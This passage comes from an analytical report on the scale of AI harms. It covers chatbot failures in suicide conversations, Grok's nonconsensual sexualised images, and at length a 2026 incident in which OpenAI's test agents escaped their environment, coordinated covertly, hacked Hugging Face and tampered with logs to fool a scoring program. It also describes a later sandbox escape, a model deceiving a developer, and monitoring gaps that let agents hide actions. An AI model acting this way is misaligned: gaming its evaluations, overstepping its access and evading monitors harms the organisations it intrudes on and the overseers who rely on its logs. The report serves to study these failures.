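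Psychological harm from chatbots passed the assessment only with difficulty. For a single conversation, nobody could say whether the harm would have occurred without the AI. The assessors escalated the cases once they had grouped them. But the group scored level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, because the scale barely covers distress or emotional dependence. The criteria also include no way to combine scores across categories, so the decision to escalate seems to have depended more on the assessors' judgement than on the written thresholds. Gomez and colleagues also understate the scale of the problem. They report about 500,000 weekly users for psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts together, but that figure is OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania alone.

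Existing laws would probably catch less. California's SB 53 sets thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident". Sixty suicides after sixty separate conversations might not count, however similar the conversations were. The EU's AI Act covers serious harm to one person's health, but developers have no measurable test for identifying such harm in chat logs. By contrast, EU rules already require financial firms to combine IT failures with the same root cause.

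Adding cases together creates another problem when the harm never stops. Gomez and colleagues call such harm a standing condition. A rule would either count it as an incident every week and soon lose its meaning, or ignore it and never be triggered. They propose borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI developers would agree on common definitions, measure the rate of distress continuously and report unusual rises.

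A tolerance is useful only if its baseline is sound. If OpenAI had set a baseline in early April 2025, it would have treated the flattering March version as normal. Developers also hold nearly all the data and have little reason to publish bad news, so an outside body would need access to that data to check the figures.

### More harm in total, less per use

To separate the effect of growing use from changes in the chatbots themselves, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and in how many the chatbot encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it:

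| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations that the chatbot handled badly (total harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share handled badly (harm per use) | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

Total harm rose, with 1.6 million additional bad conversations, because use grew faster than the chatbots improved. A reader might miss this increase by looking only at the bottom row, and would conclude that chatbots were getting worse if they saw only the middle row.

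The table depends on some large assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to every chatbot in both years, although OpenAI published it in October 2025 for ChatGPT alone. They inferred the share of bad answers from OpenAI's tests: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. But OpenAI chose those test conversations because models were likely to fail them, and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. So the true number of bad conversations is probably much lower than 4 million.

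The trend is more reliable than the totals because errors that affect both years equally cancel out, but other errors do not. For example, if ChatGPT had 60% of users in late 2025 and its competitors had not improved at all, about 29% of answers across all chatbots would have been bad in those months, rather than the estimated 8%. Harm per use would still have fallen, but by less. The method also applies one failure rate to the whole period from January 2024 to July 2025, so it could not detect any extra harm from the flattering versions of GPT-4o. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell, and a 10% probability that both rose. In the remaining 32% of simulations, the trends were too weak to classify.

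Total harm and harm per use both count a clumsy reply to a passing remark the same as a reply that helps push someone towards suicide, so neither measures severity. Four million badly handled conversations would lead to four deaths if one in a million were fatal, and to 40 if one in 100,000 were. To find the real proportion, researchers would have to follow people after their conversations and compare them with similar people who received better answers.

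If ChatGPT caused even some of the deaths and hospital admissions reporters have found, the pooled harm would be at level 3, or "substantial". This is one level below Knight Capital's loss and the money Robodebt took, though a level on the scale for deaths is not equivalent to the same level for money.

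## Sexualised images without consent: "nudify" apps and Grok

Distress and humiliation are also the main harms when someone uses AI to undress a person in a photograph. "Nudify" apps, which exist only to do this, had been on sale for years before users of the social network X began asking Grok, a general chatbot, for similar images in late 2025. The apps and Grok cause similar harm, so they make a closer comparison than a trading program and a coding agent.

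### Apps with one purpose

A nudify app turns a photograph of a clothed person, usually a woman or girl, into a fake nude or sexual image. Indicator's mid-2025 article *AI nudifiers pivot to video* dates the problem back six years. Nudify sites charge a monthly subscription or sell coins that customers exchange for images, and a growing number also make short videos.

*‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos* (Murphy, 2023) reports that the analysis company Graphika counted 24 million visitors to "nudify" sites in September 2023. ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 sites that together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, 9 million of them on the largest. Only two of the 163 sites that seemed to be accessible from the UK checked that users were adults. The two visitor totals may cover different sites, so they are weak evidence of growth.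 They also don't show how many images the sites make, which outsiders cannot count because the images go to the customer.

Victims are just as hard to count. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 46 women and four men to deepfake pornography. The 46 are about one in six of the women in the Parliament, but the count includes several kinds of exposure. Eight members, all women, appeared in fake sexual images that were still online. Another 22 were featured on pages that showed their portrait or biography and linked to a nudify tool. Some of the rest appeared only in search results for images that may never have existed.

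Nudify apps have a single purpose, but many probably run on adapted versions of general image models, which Wang and colleagues' rule would still count as general. Hoffmann (2025) points out in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that outsiders usually cannot tell which model a harmful product uses. Comparing nudify apps with Grok therefore compares single-purpose services with a general one, and cannot isolate the effect of the model.

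### Grok's replies on X

Grok is made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. Grok's account on X answers users in public, and during December 2025 more and more of them asked it to undress people in other users' photos. The Independent reports that X introduced a feature for altering photos on 29 December. Two days later Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

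Three other researchers or groups sampled Grok's images. Bouchaud (2026) analysed them in *Grok Unleashed* for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, measured an hourly rate, reported in The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which studies online hate, estimated a total.

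| Estimate by | Sample | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire; no hourly rate or total |
| Oh | Grok's posts over 24 hours | 5 to 6 January | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
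| CCDH | 20,000 images, chosen at random | 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |

Gomez and colleagues attribute the figure of 6,700 images an hour to AI Forensics, but it comes from Oh. CCDH's total averages about 11,400 an hour over the 11 days it covers.

Definitions probably explain much of the difference. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and applied that share to all 4.6 million images. Sampling error would change the total by only about 1%. But CCDH counted images of men as well as women, and of anyone in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that the group did not examine the original photos or determine whether anyone had consented.

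CCDH's estimate for children is less precise because it is based on 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which CCDH scaled up to 23,338. Even if CCDH classified every image correctly, sampling error means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

On the day Oh measured Grok's output, the five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 new ones an hour. Even if that figure is per site, Grok posted about 17 times as many as all five combined. This comparison covers only published images. If one in ten of the 40 million monthly visitors to nudify sites made a single image, those sites would produce 4 million a month, more than CCDH's total for Grok. So although Grok clearly published more in early January, nudify sites may have made at least as many images over the year.

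### Restrictions in January

X and Musk had plenty of warning. The Star describes a 23-year-old student who found on New Year's Day that two strangers had used Grok to undress her in a photo. She and her friends reported the images to X but got no reply, and the images were still up about a week later. On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, but he did not announce any change to Grok.

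On 8 January, X began limiting image generation to paying users. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that these users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. On 14 January, X said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that X blocked Grok from generating such pictures of real people where they were illegal.

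On X, the restrictions cut the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire from about half to below 10% by 13 or 14 January. This rapid drop suggests that X could have added the safeguards before it launched the feature. At Oh's rate, each day of delay added about 160,000 images. The time to stop was about 11 days, counting from Musk's post on 3 January.

Grok's separate app and website stayed open. AI Forensics reports that on 20 January people could still use Grok to sexualise images of individuals, and that material made outside X was often far more explicit.

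### Investigations without a verdict

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, blocking Grok on 12 January. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), a machine-written summary, says that some countries later lifted their bans because of new safety measures.

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X the same day. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in mid-October, with no finding or fine. By then Ofcom had narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. If X has broken the law, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

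The European Commission opened its own case in late January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), one issue is whether X should have sent the Commission a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The case was still pending in early December 2026.

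EU and UK rules both leave gaps. AI Forensics says that in January the EU's Digital Services Act covered Grok's posts on X but not Grok's own app and website. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside the UK's Online Safety Act. An EU ban on nudification tools took effect in December 2026, but Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if regulators do not enforce the existing ones.

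### Why Grok published so many

Four things could explain why Grok published so many more images than the nudify sites: free access, publication to a large audience, weak safeguards and the system's generality.

Free access mattered, since free accounts had made 78% of Grok's images before the restriction. A narrow app could also be free, but its owner would need another way to pay for computing. xAI could afford to offer free images to attract users to Grok and X.

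Grok's ability to post images publicly probably mattered more. Bouchaud found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies, nearly all of them under someone else's post, so an altered photo could appear where the woman and her followers would see it. A nudify app's customer has to find somewhere to post the image.

Narrow services can gain some of a large platform's reach. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* reports that Meta ran more than 25,000 ads for these services in 2025. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* found that Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of 85 sampled nudify sites. A single-purpose bot could have posted images in replies on X, as Grok did, if X had allowed it.

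Weak safeguards cannot explain the gap between Grok and nudify apps, because those apps are designed to undress people. But they do help explain why so many of these images came from Grok rather than another leading chatbot. ChatGPT refused to put real people in sexualised clothing when Bloomberg tested it. Other chatbots' safeguards were still imperfect. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a Wired report that people had also used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make such images. But xAI seems to have invested unusually little in prevention. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

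The timing is evidence against generality as the direct cause of the surge. Grok was already a general system in late December, when it posted about a fourteenth as many images as during the surge, and it was still general in mid-January, when the sexualised share fell sharply. Over this period, X changed the feature and its safeguards, and Musk publicised the feature.

However, Grok's generality had an indirect effect. A social network could hardly justify a built-in bot that only undressed people in photos, but Grok also answered questions and edited harmless pictures. These uses gave it a legitimate place on X and a large audience before the abuse began.

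Grok also widened the range of abuse. It attempted to depict almost any humiliation a user could describe, and one user asked it to make a cancer survivor bald. But it usually refused to produce full nudity on X. Its images were often milder than those from nudify apps but more public, so it is hard to say which did more harm per image.

### Copies that outlast the feature

X could change what Grok produced for everyone at once, much as OpenAI replaced its flattering model, but this did not remove images already posted. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* reports that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible in posts on 15 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that an image could remain available at its direct web address after X removed the post. Anyone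 who has saved a copy can also post it again, which prolongs the harm. In the PocketOS case, by contrast, a spare copy of the data undid most of the harm.

Closing a website has similar limits. Shultz and colleagues found that search engines still listed results for 26 members of the European Parliament from sites that had gone offline. They want search engines to delete every result for a site once authorities seize it.

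Removal laws set deadlines for platforms but rely on victims to request removal. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. Shultz and colleagues note that the UK has adopted the same deadline, while the EU has no fixed one. At the rate Oh reported, Grok would have posted more than 320,000 new images in 48 hours.

Indicator expects the American law to help, because an audit found that X consistently removed intimate images when people complained under copyright law. But Indicator doubts that bikini pictures would qualify. Regulation also fails to reach much of the harm, because most of it occurs on small, often offshore sites, and the EU's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms.

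Matching tools can stop some copies of an image without a new complaint each time. StopNCII stores a digital fingerprint of a known image, called a hash, and participating platforms block uploads that match it. This works only for images that someone has already submitted, so it offers little protection against a generator that makes a new image for every request. AI Forensics notes that X uses StopNCII but gives no figures for how many images it blocked. One influencer told Bloomberg that websites had finally begun to take down older fakes of her when Grok started producing new ones.

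### Counting images or counting people

There were fewer than three million victims, because the three million images include pictures of consenting adults. Indicator noticed that adult content creators were asking Grok to undress their own photos to attract attention. Some people may also appear in many images. MrDeepFakes, a large forum for fake sexual videos that closed in 2025, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak, or about 11 per person. At that ratio, the New York Times estimate of 1.8 million images would mean about 160,000 women, but nobody has shown that the ratio holds for Grok.

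A count can also understate the harm. It leaves out images that people made privately on Grok's website, and it treats a bikini picture of an adult celebrity the same as a sexualised picture of a child. Most victims were probably not celebrities, since only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed public figures. For a private individual, one image seen by classmates or an employer may do more damage than fifty seen only by strangers.

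Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might score 2 or 3 on the five-level severity scale, while millions together would reach 4 or 5. Under the scale's written thresholds, however, the whole episode got no higher than level 3, as with psychological harm from chatbots. The higher score therefore rests on judgement rather than the thresholds. Reporting rules that treat each incident separately would not capture the accumulated harm.

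Counting victims would be better than counting images. Investigators could count each victim once and grade the harm to her by how explicit the images were, how many people saw them, how long they stayed up and whether she was a child. They could then report the number of victims in each grade, for Grok and for nudify apps over the same period. This would not settle whether 100,000 moderate humiliations are worse than a few deaths, but it would avoid hiding that question behind a single total. It would also miss some of the harm that Shultz and colleagues fear for women in politics, because a woman who decides not to stand for office after seeing what happened to others may never appear in an image herself.

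## OpenAI's agents and the breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents left the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to do this, whereas Grok made each of its images at a user's request. OpenAI and Hugging Face both published accounts of the incident, and OpenAI asked two research groups to examine it. The record therefore shows in unusual detail what many copies of a general system did at once, and how long people took to notice, understand and respond.

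### Several start dates and one end date

Accounts give the same end date for the attack, 13 July, but different start dates. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) dates the first attempt to leave the test environment to about 9 July and quotes Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's co-founder, as saying that the intrusion at his company ran from 11 to 13 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) gives 9 to 13 July, based on Hugging Face's reconstruction. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's report puts the start at 8 July, after related activity going back to May.

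The dates differ mainly because they mark different events, such as the first misbehaviour inside OpenAI and the first entry into Hugging Face. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face also corrected the duration in its own account. By the narrowest count, the agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days.

METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the week from 7 to 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected a handful of agents but found 1,200, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other.

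The agents had a common reason to misbehave. They were all working on the same set of hacking problems, and the experts who wrote the test suspected that some were impossible. Forlini reports that 93% of the problems discussed on the message board were among the hardest 22%. This was a correlated failure within a single company, in which hundreds of copies of similar models took the same kind of shortcut when they met the same obstacle.

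Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions by the agents during the attack, or two or three a minute on average. Knight Capital's trading program made that many trades in 12 seconds. But the agents tried many different kinds of action, and when one failed, as most did, they tried something else. Hugging Face's staff therefore had to work out the combined effect of thousands of dissimilar actions.

### Twelve days at OpenAI

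Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Wolf said in November that his security team saw many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, and quickly realised that this was no ordinary human attacker, according to ETN's Finnish report *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. Running so many agents at once broadened the attack but also exposed it.

It is unclear exactly when Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The attack ended on 13 July, so this would put detection on Saturday 11 July, the first day of the intrusion. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the following Thursday, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Detection therefore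 took between a few hours and about two days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed the response.

Hugging Face used language models to sort through the logs of the attack, which it says took hours instead of the days people would usually have needed. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one, so it switched to an open model on its own computers. It could then tell what the agents had done, but not whose they were.

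OpenAI also did not know at first that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

Published figures for this delay vary. Forlini counts "a week" from the end of the attack to 20 July, while Tom's Hardware counts ten days from the start of the intrusion to the public statement. The first harmful action was on 8 July, and OpenAI found out 12 days later. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is accurate about the alert, but Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by then.

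Knight Capital was running the program that harmed it, whereas Hugging Face had to stop the attack without knowing where it came from. OpenAI could have shut down the agents, but it didn't learn of its role until a week after the attack had ended.

OpenAI's report explains part of the delay. The company's monitoring did not warn the researchers running the test, and the models lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products. OpenAI also conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) in August that reading agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring" and that he did not understand why leading AI companies failed to do it.

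### What Hugging Face lost

Hugging Face found that the agents had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content they opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to the hacking tests. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, and checked that its published software was clean. In November, Wolf said the agents had stolen no critical data.

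The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and reported the incident to the police. These steps could not undo the exposure of information the agents had already read, but that information seems to have had little value to anyone outside the test. OpenAI later found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. It deactivated and encrypted the research prototype that had led the attack.

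Neither company has published a total cost. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, so that figure is not an estimate of the loss. The known costs are for staff working around the clock, outside investigators and rebuilding machines. A total between $100,000 and several million dollars seems plausible, which would be level 2 or the bottom of level 3 on the five-level severity scale.

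### Incidents found months later

Other AI companies then began to find and disclose incidents of their own, many of them older than the one at Hugging Face:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | From 8 July | 20 July | 12 days |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | 6 to 11 weeks |
| Three companies (Google) | May | By 18 September | Less than five months |
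| A further hacking incident (Anthropic) | January | August | About seven months |

The Medicare portal is open to the public and holds totals for health spending and drug subsidies. The Australian government said that the agent had accessed no personal information, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). An intrusion that causes no damage and takes no private data gives the victim little reason to look for it. OpenAI found this one only after the Hugging Face breach prompted it to review its models' activity, and Australia did not hear about it until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to notify his government. That delay was separate from the delay in detecting the intrusion, and better monitoring would not have shortened it.

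Anthropic searched harder, reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and announced on 30 July that its models had hacked into real organisations in three incidents. In all three, Anthropic had given the model a fictional scenario and told it to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information, so a record of a model breaking into a real company would have looked much like a record of it doing the exercise properly. The search missed at least one case, the January incident, which Anthropic found in August.

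The size of the search helps explain the miss, because false alarms outnumber rare cases here, as they can in OpenAI's estimates of psychosis. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of the 141,000 runs would give reviewers 1,410 false alarms to read along with the three real incidents. A stricter filter would reduce their work but miss more incidents. Reviewers also depend on logs that the agents may have altered. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had put much of their effort into tampering with the logs of their own actions, chiefly to deceive the program that scored the test.

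It is harder to tell when Google learned of its May incidents, because it confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked. It may have known for months or for days. An outside firm, Irregular, ran the tests, and it also ran tests in which models from Anthropic and Meta reached real targets. Irregular said that Meta's incident, disclosed on 5 August, involved the same problem in the test environment that Anthropic had described a week earlier. A shared contractor can thus spread one mistake across competing developers, as a shared hiring vendor can across employers. Once somebody finds the mistake, a shared contractor can also help other developers detect it sooner, though the news about Google took another six weeks to come out.

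Transluce, an outside research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported on 28 September that it had found failed attempts to hack a Canadian government website, made on 28 May and 9 June. It could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. The Canadian government found no sign of a breach, so there was no damage that might have revealed the attempts sooner.

These delays are much shorter than Robodebt's and have a different cause. Unlike the Australian officials, the AI companies mostly did not know what was going wrong. They found these cases by looking for them, and their counts do not include cases that left no recognisable trace.

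### Notices, pauses and a lawsuit

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, he alleges in the complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested the claim, and not every loss of control is a successful attack. The count of incidents can be lower than the count of organisations notified because one incident can affect several organisations.

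Disclosure rules were weak. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most serious ones. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about a separate incident in which agents took over a German wiki. If the deadline runs from the day the developer learns of an incident, a company with poor monitoring can comply with the law and still report an incident many months after it happened.

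OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models twice. The first pause came in July, after the Hugging Face disclosure. Condon's (2026) *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* reports that OpenAI announced the second on 25 September, hours after saying it was reviewing incidents on US government websites. Another reason for the second pause, according to later reports, was that one of OpenAI's research models had exploited a configuration error on 20 September to get limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the pause from that day to 1 October, when training resumed.

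Pausing a system prevents new harm only from that system, and only during the pause. The first pause could not address the Medicare access in June, which OpenAI had not yet discovered. The changes OpenAI made over the summer also did not prevent the escape in September. Still, an 11-day pause gave OpenAI time to test its defences.

The September incident suggests that OpenAI had become much better at detecting incidents but little better at stopping them, if the California complaint is right. The complaint says that OpenAI noticed the model's behaviour within minutes, compared with 12 days in July. But the training run did not stop automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had promised in August to escalate faster and to halt certain activity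 when staff could not quickly explain an alert.

Telling an agent to stop is less reliable than cutting it off. In October Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos 5 had tried to deceive a real software developer during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that summer. Anthropic found it very hard to divert the model once the attack had begun, even by telling it that real people were involved.

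During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before resuming training, this time with internet access blocked. OpenAI reported no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. In October, however, METR and Redwood said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

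By December, OpenAI was training again under tighter restrictions. It had postponed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the model's unauthorised behaviour, and it faced a lawsuit that could lead to penalties and a court order to change its practices. The evidence that its monitoring now works comes mostly from OpenAI.

### A far costlier attack with no AI

Nine years before the Hugging Face incident, a much simpler program did far more damage. On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya, which contained no AI, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world within hours. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, whose hackers had slipped it into an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It then copied itself from computer to computer and scrambled the data on each one. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not get their data back.

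NotPetya was narrow, since it did one thing, and it was extremely fast. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that one large Ukrainian bank lost its network in about 45 seconds. He also published a White House estimate that the attack had cost more than $10 billion in total, just above the top of level 4 on the severity scale but below level 5. Even if Hugging Face had lost $10 million, which is probably an overestimate, NotPetya would have done a thousand times as much damage.

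Victims noticed the attack immediately because their screens went dark, but this did not help them. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took its staff ten days. They could rebuild the network only because an office in Ghana had been offline during the attack and had an intact copy of a vital directory, much as a forgotten backup rescued PocketOS. The drug maker Merck disputed a $1.4 billion claim with its insurers until they settled in January 2024.

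Unlike NotPetya, OpenAI's agents could look for another method when one failed, and they could learn from each other. NotPetya could try only the few methods its programmers had built in. When one agent found a way to get data from Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using it within hours, according to METR. Copies of NotPetya did not share new methods, so each copy had only those the first one had.

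Yet the agents did far less harm, most obviously because they had no reason to destroy anything. OpenAI first said that they were looking for the answers to the test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. On either account, they were seeking information. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud systems only simulated the action. NotPetya, by contrast, was designed to destroy data.

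The breadth of the attacks also made a difference. NotPetya infected thousands of organisations through shared software and the connections between their offices, while the serious part of the agents' intrusion took place in one company. Because the agents ran on OpenAI's computers, Hugging Face could shut them out and OpenAI could switch them off. NotPetya ran on its victims' machines, and nobody could recall it. The agents would have been harder to stop if they had copied the models' weights to computers elsewhere, but there is no report that they did.

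The loss stayed small partly because of the agents' aim, which OpenAI had not chosen for them. A lack of ability explains less of this. The agents reached several of Hugging Face's internal systems, and someone with the same access who wanted to do damage could probably have done a lot.

### A warning or a security lapse

Cotra considers the incident far more severe than any earlier public case of an AI system pursuing aims its developer did not intend. She feels it is more than halfway from the cheating on tests that researchers knew about six months earlier to AI systems taking over, and she is not sure there will be another warning before it is too late. She bases this personal judgement on the agents' motives and what they managed to do, so an incident can be severe in this sense even if it does little harm. She also gives no scale that others could use to check her "more than halfway"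 estimate.

Others see a familiar kind of failure. Jake Williams, a security expert, told TechCrunch that any model able to do what OpenAI described "was not fully contained in a sandbox" (an isolated test environment), and called it a failure of control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some experts think OpenAI is wrongly blaming the technology. They have good grounds, since OpenAI gave agents tasks that may have been impossible, removed safeguards, and missed the warning signs. Hugging Face also shut the intruders out within days, using ordinary security staff and some help from AI.

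Both readings of the July incident can be right, because one concerns what the agents could have done and the other what OpenAI should have done. They differ more in what they imply about future incidents. If the July incident was mainly an ordinary lapse, companies that isolate their tests properly and read their logs should see few others like it. The September escape is evidence against this, because it happened after OpenAI had tightened its security. So are the flaws that OpenAI's agents found during the pause, which its engineers had missed. But the known incidents of 2026 caused little lasting damage, and OpenAI appears to have caught the September one within minutes. An agent that sets out to do harm, or that destroys something valuable while pursuing another goal, would be a harder test of that progress, because two hours is a long time when an attack can disable a bank's network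 in 45 seconds.

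## Biological weapons: specialised design tools and language models

A biological weapon could do far more harm than NotPetya, because a disease that spreads from person to person can kill millions and nobody can recall it. As Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, no biological attack has yet relied on AI. The evidence therefore comes from experiments, history and expert judgement about what AI systems might make possible.

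### More attackers or worse attacks

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argues that language models and biological design tools pose different dangers. Language models could let more people do harm that is already possible, because they explain existing knowledge to people without training. Biological design tools learn from data on proteins or genes and propose new ones. They could make the worst possible harm more severe, because they might help experts create something more dangerous than anything in nature.

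A hypothetical example shows the difference. Suppose that over a century 1,000 people try to start an epidemic, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and that a successful attack kills 200,000 people. A language model makes success ten times as likely, and a design tool makes each success ten times as deadly:

| | Expected successful attacks | Deaths per successful attack | Expected deaths |
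|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1 | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Language model only | 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Design tool only | 0.1 | 2 million | 200,000 |
| Both | 1 | 2 million | 2 million |

The language model and the design tool raise expected deaths by the same amount, but only the design tool makes an attack more severe, moving it from level 4 to level 5 on the five-level scale. This conflicts with the claim that the most severe harms always come from general systems. In Sandbrink's account, a narrow tool raises the maximum severity of an attack, while the general system increases the number of people who can carry out attacks close to that maximum. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* makes a similar argument: an expert who wanted to develop a new weapon would need a model with strong biological abilities, not one that can do almost everything.

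The number of attackers still matters a great deal. Biological attacks are rare partly because the people who want to commit them seldom have the expertise and resources. If a language model supplied some of the expertise, there would be more attempts, and it would be more likely that at least one did as much harm as the available technology allows. Several outbreaks at once could also overwhelm hospitals that would have coped with one.

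Transformer's article on biorisk cites an estimate that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520, so a known disease can reach level 5 without a design tool. Sandbrink is most concerned about even worse diseases, including ones that could threaten humanity's existence. He suggests that evolution may limit how dangerous natural pathogens become, and that design tools might one day overcome those limits. In 2023 he described the risks from both kinds of AI as still largely speculative.

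Design tools are narrow because they do one kind of scientific work, but some are hard to classify. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, counts the most adaptable biological models as general-purpose because scientists can use them for many tasks within biology. These models are still far narrower than a chatbot, and the people who use them well usually know some biology.

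### What design tools have shown

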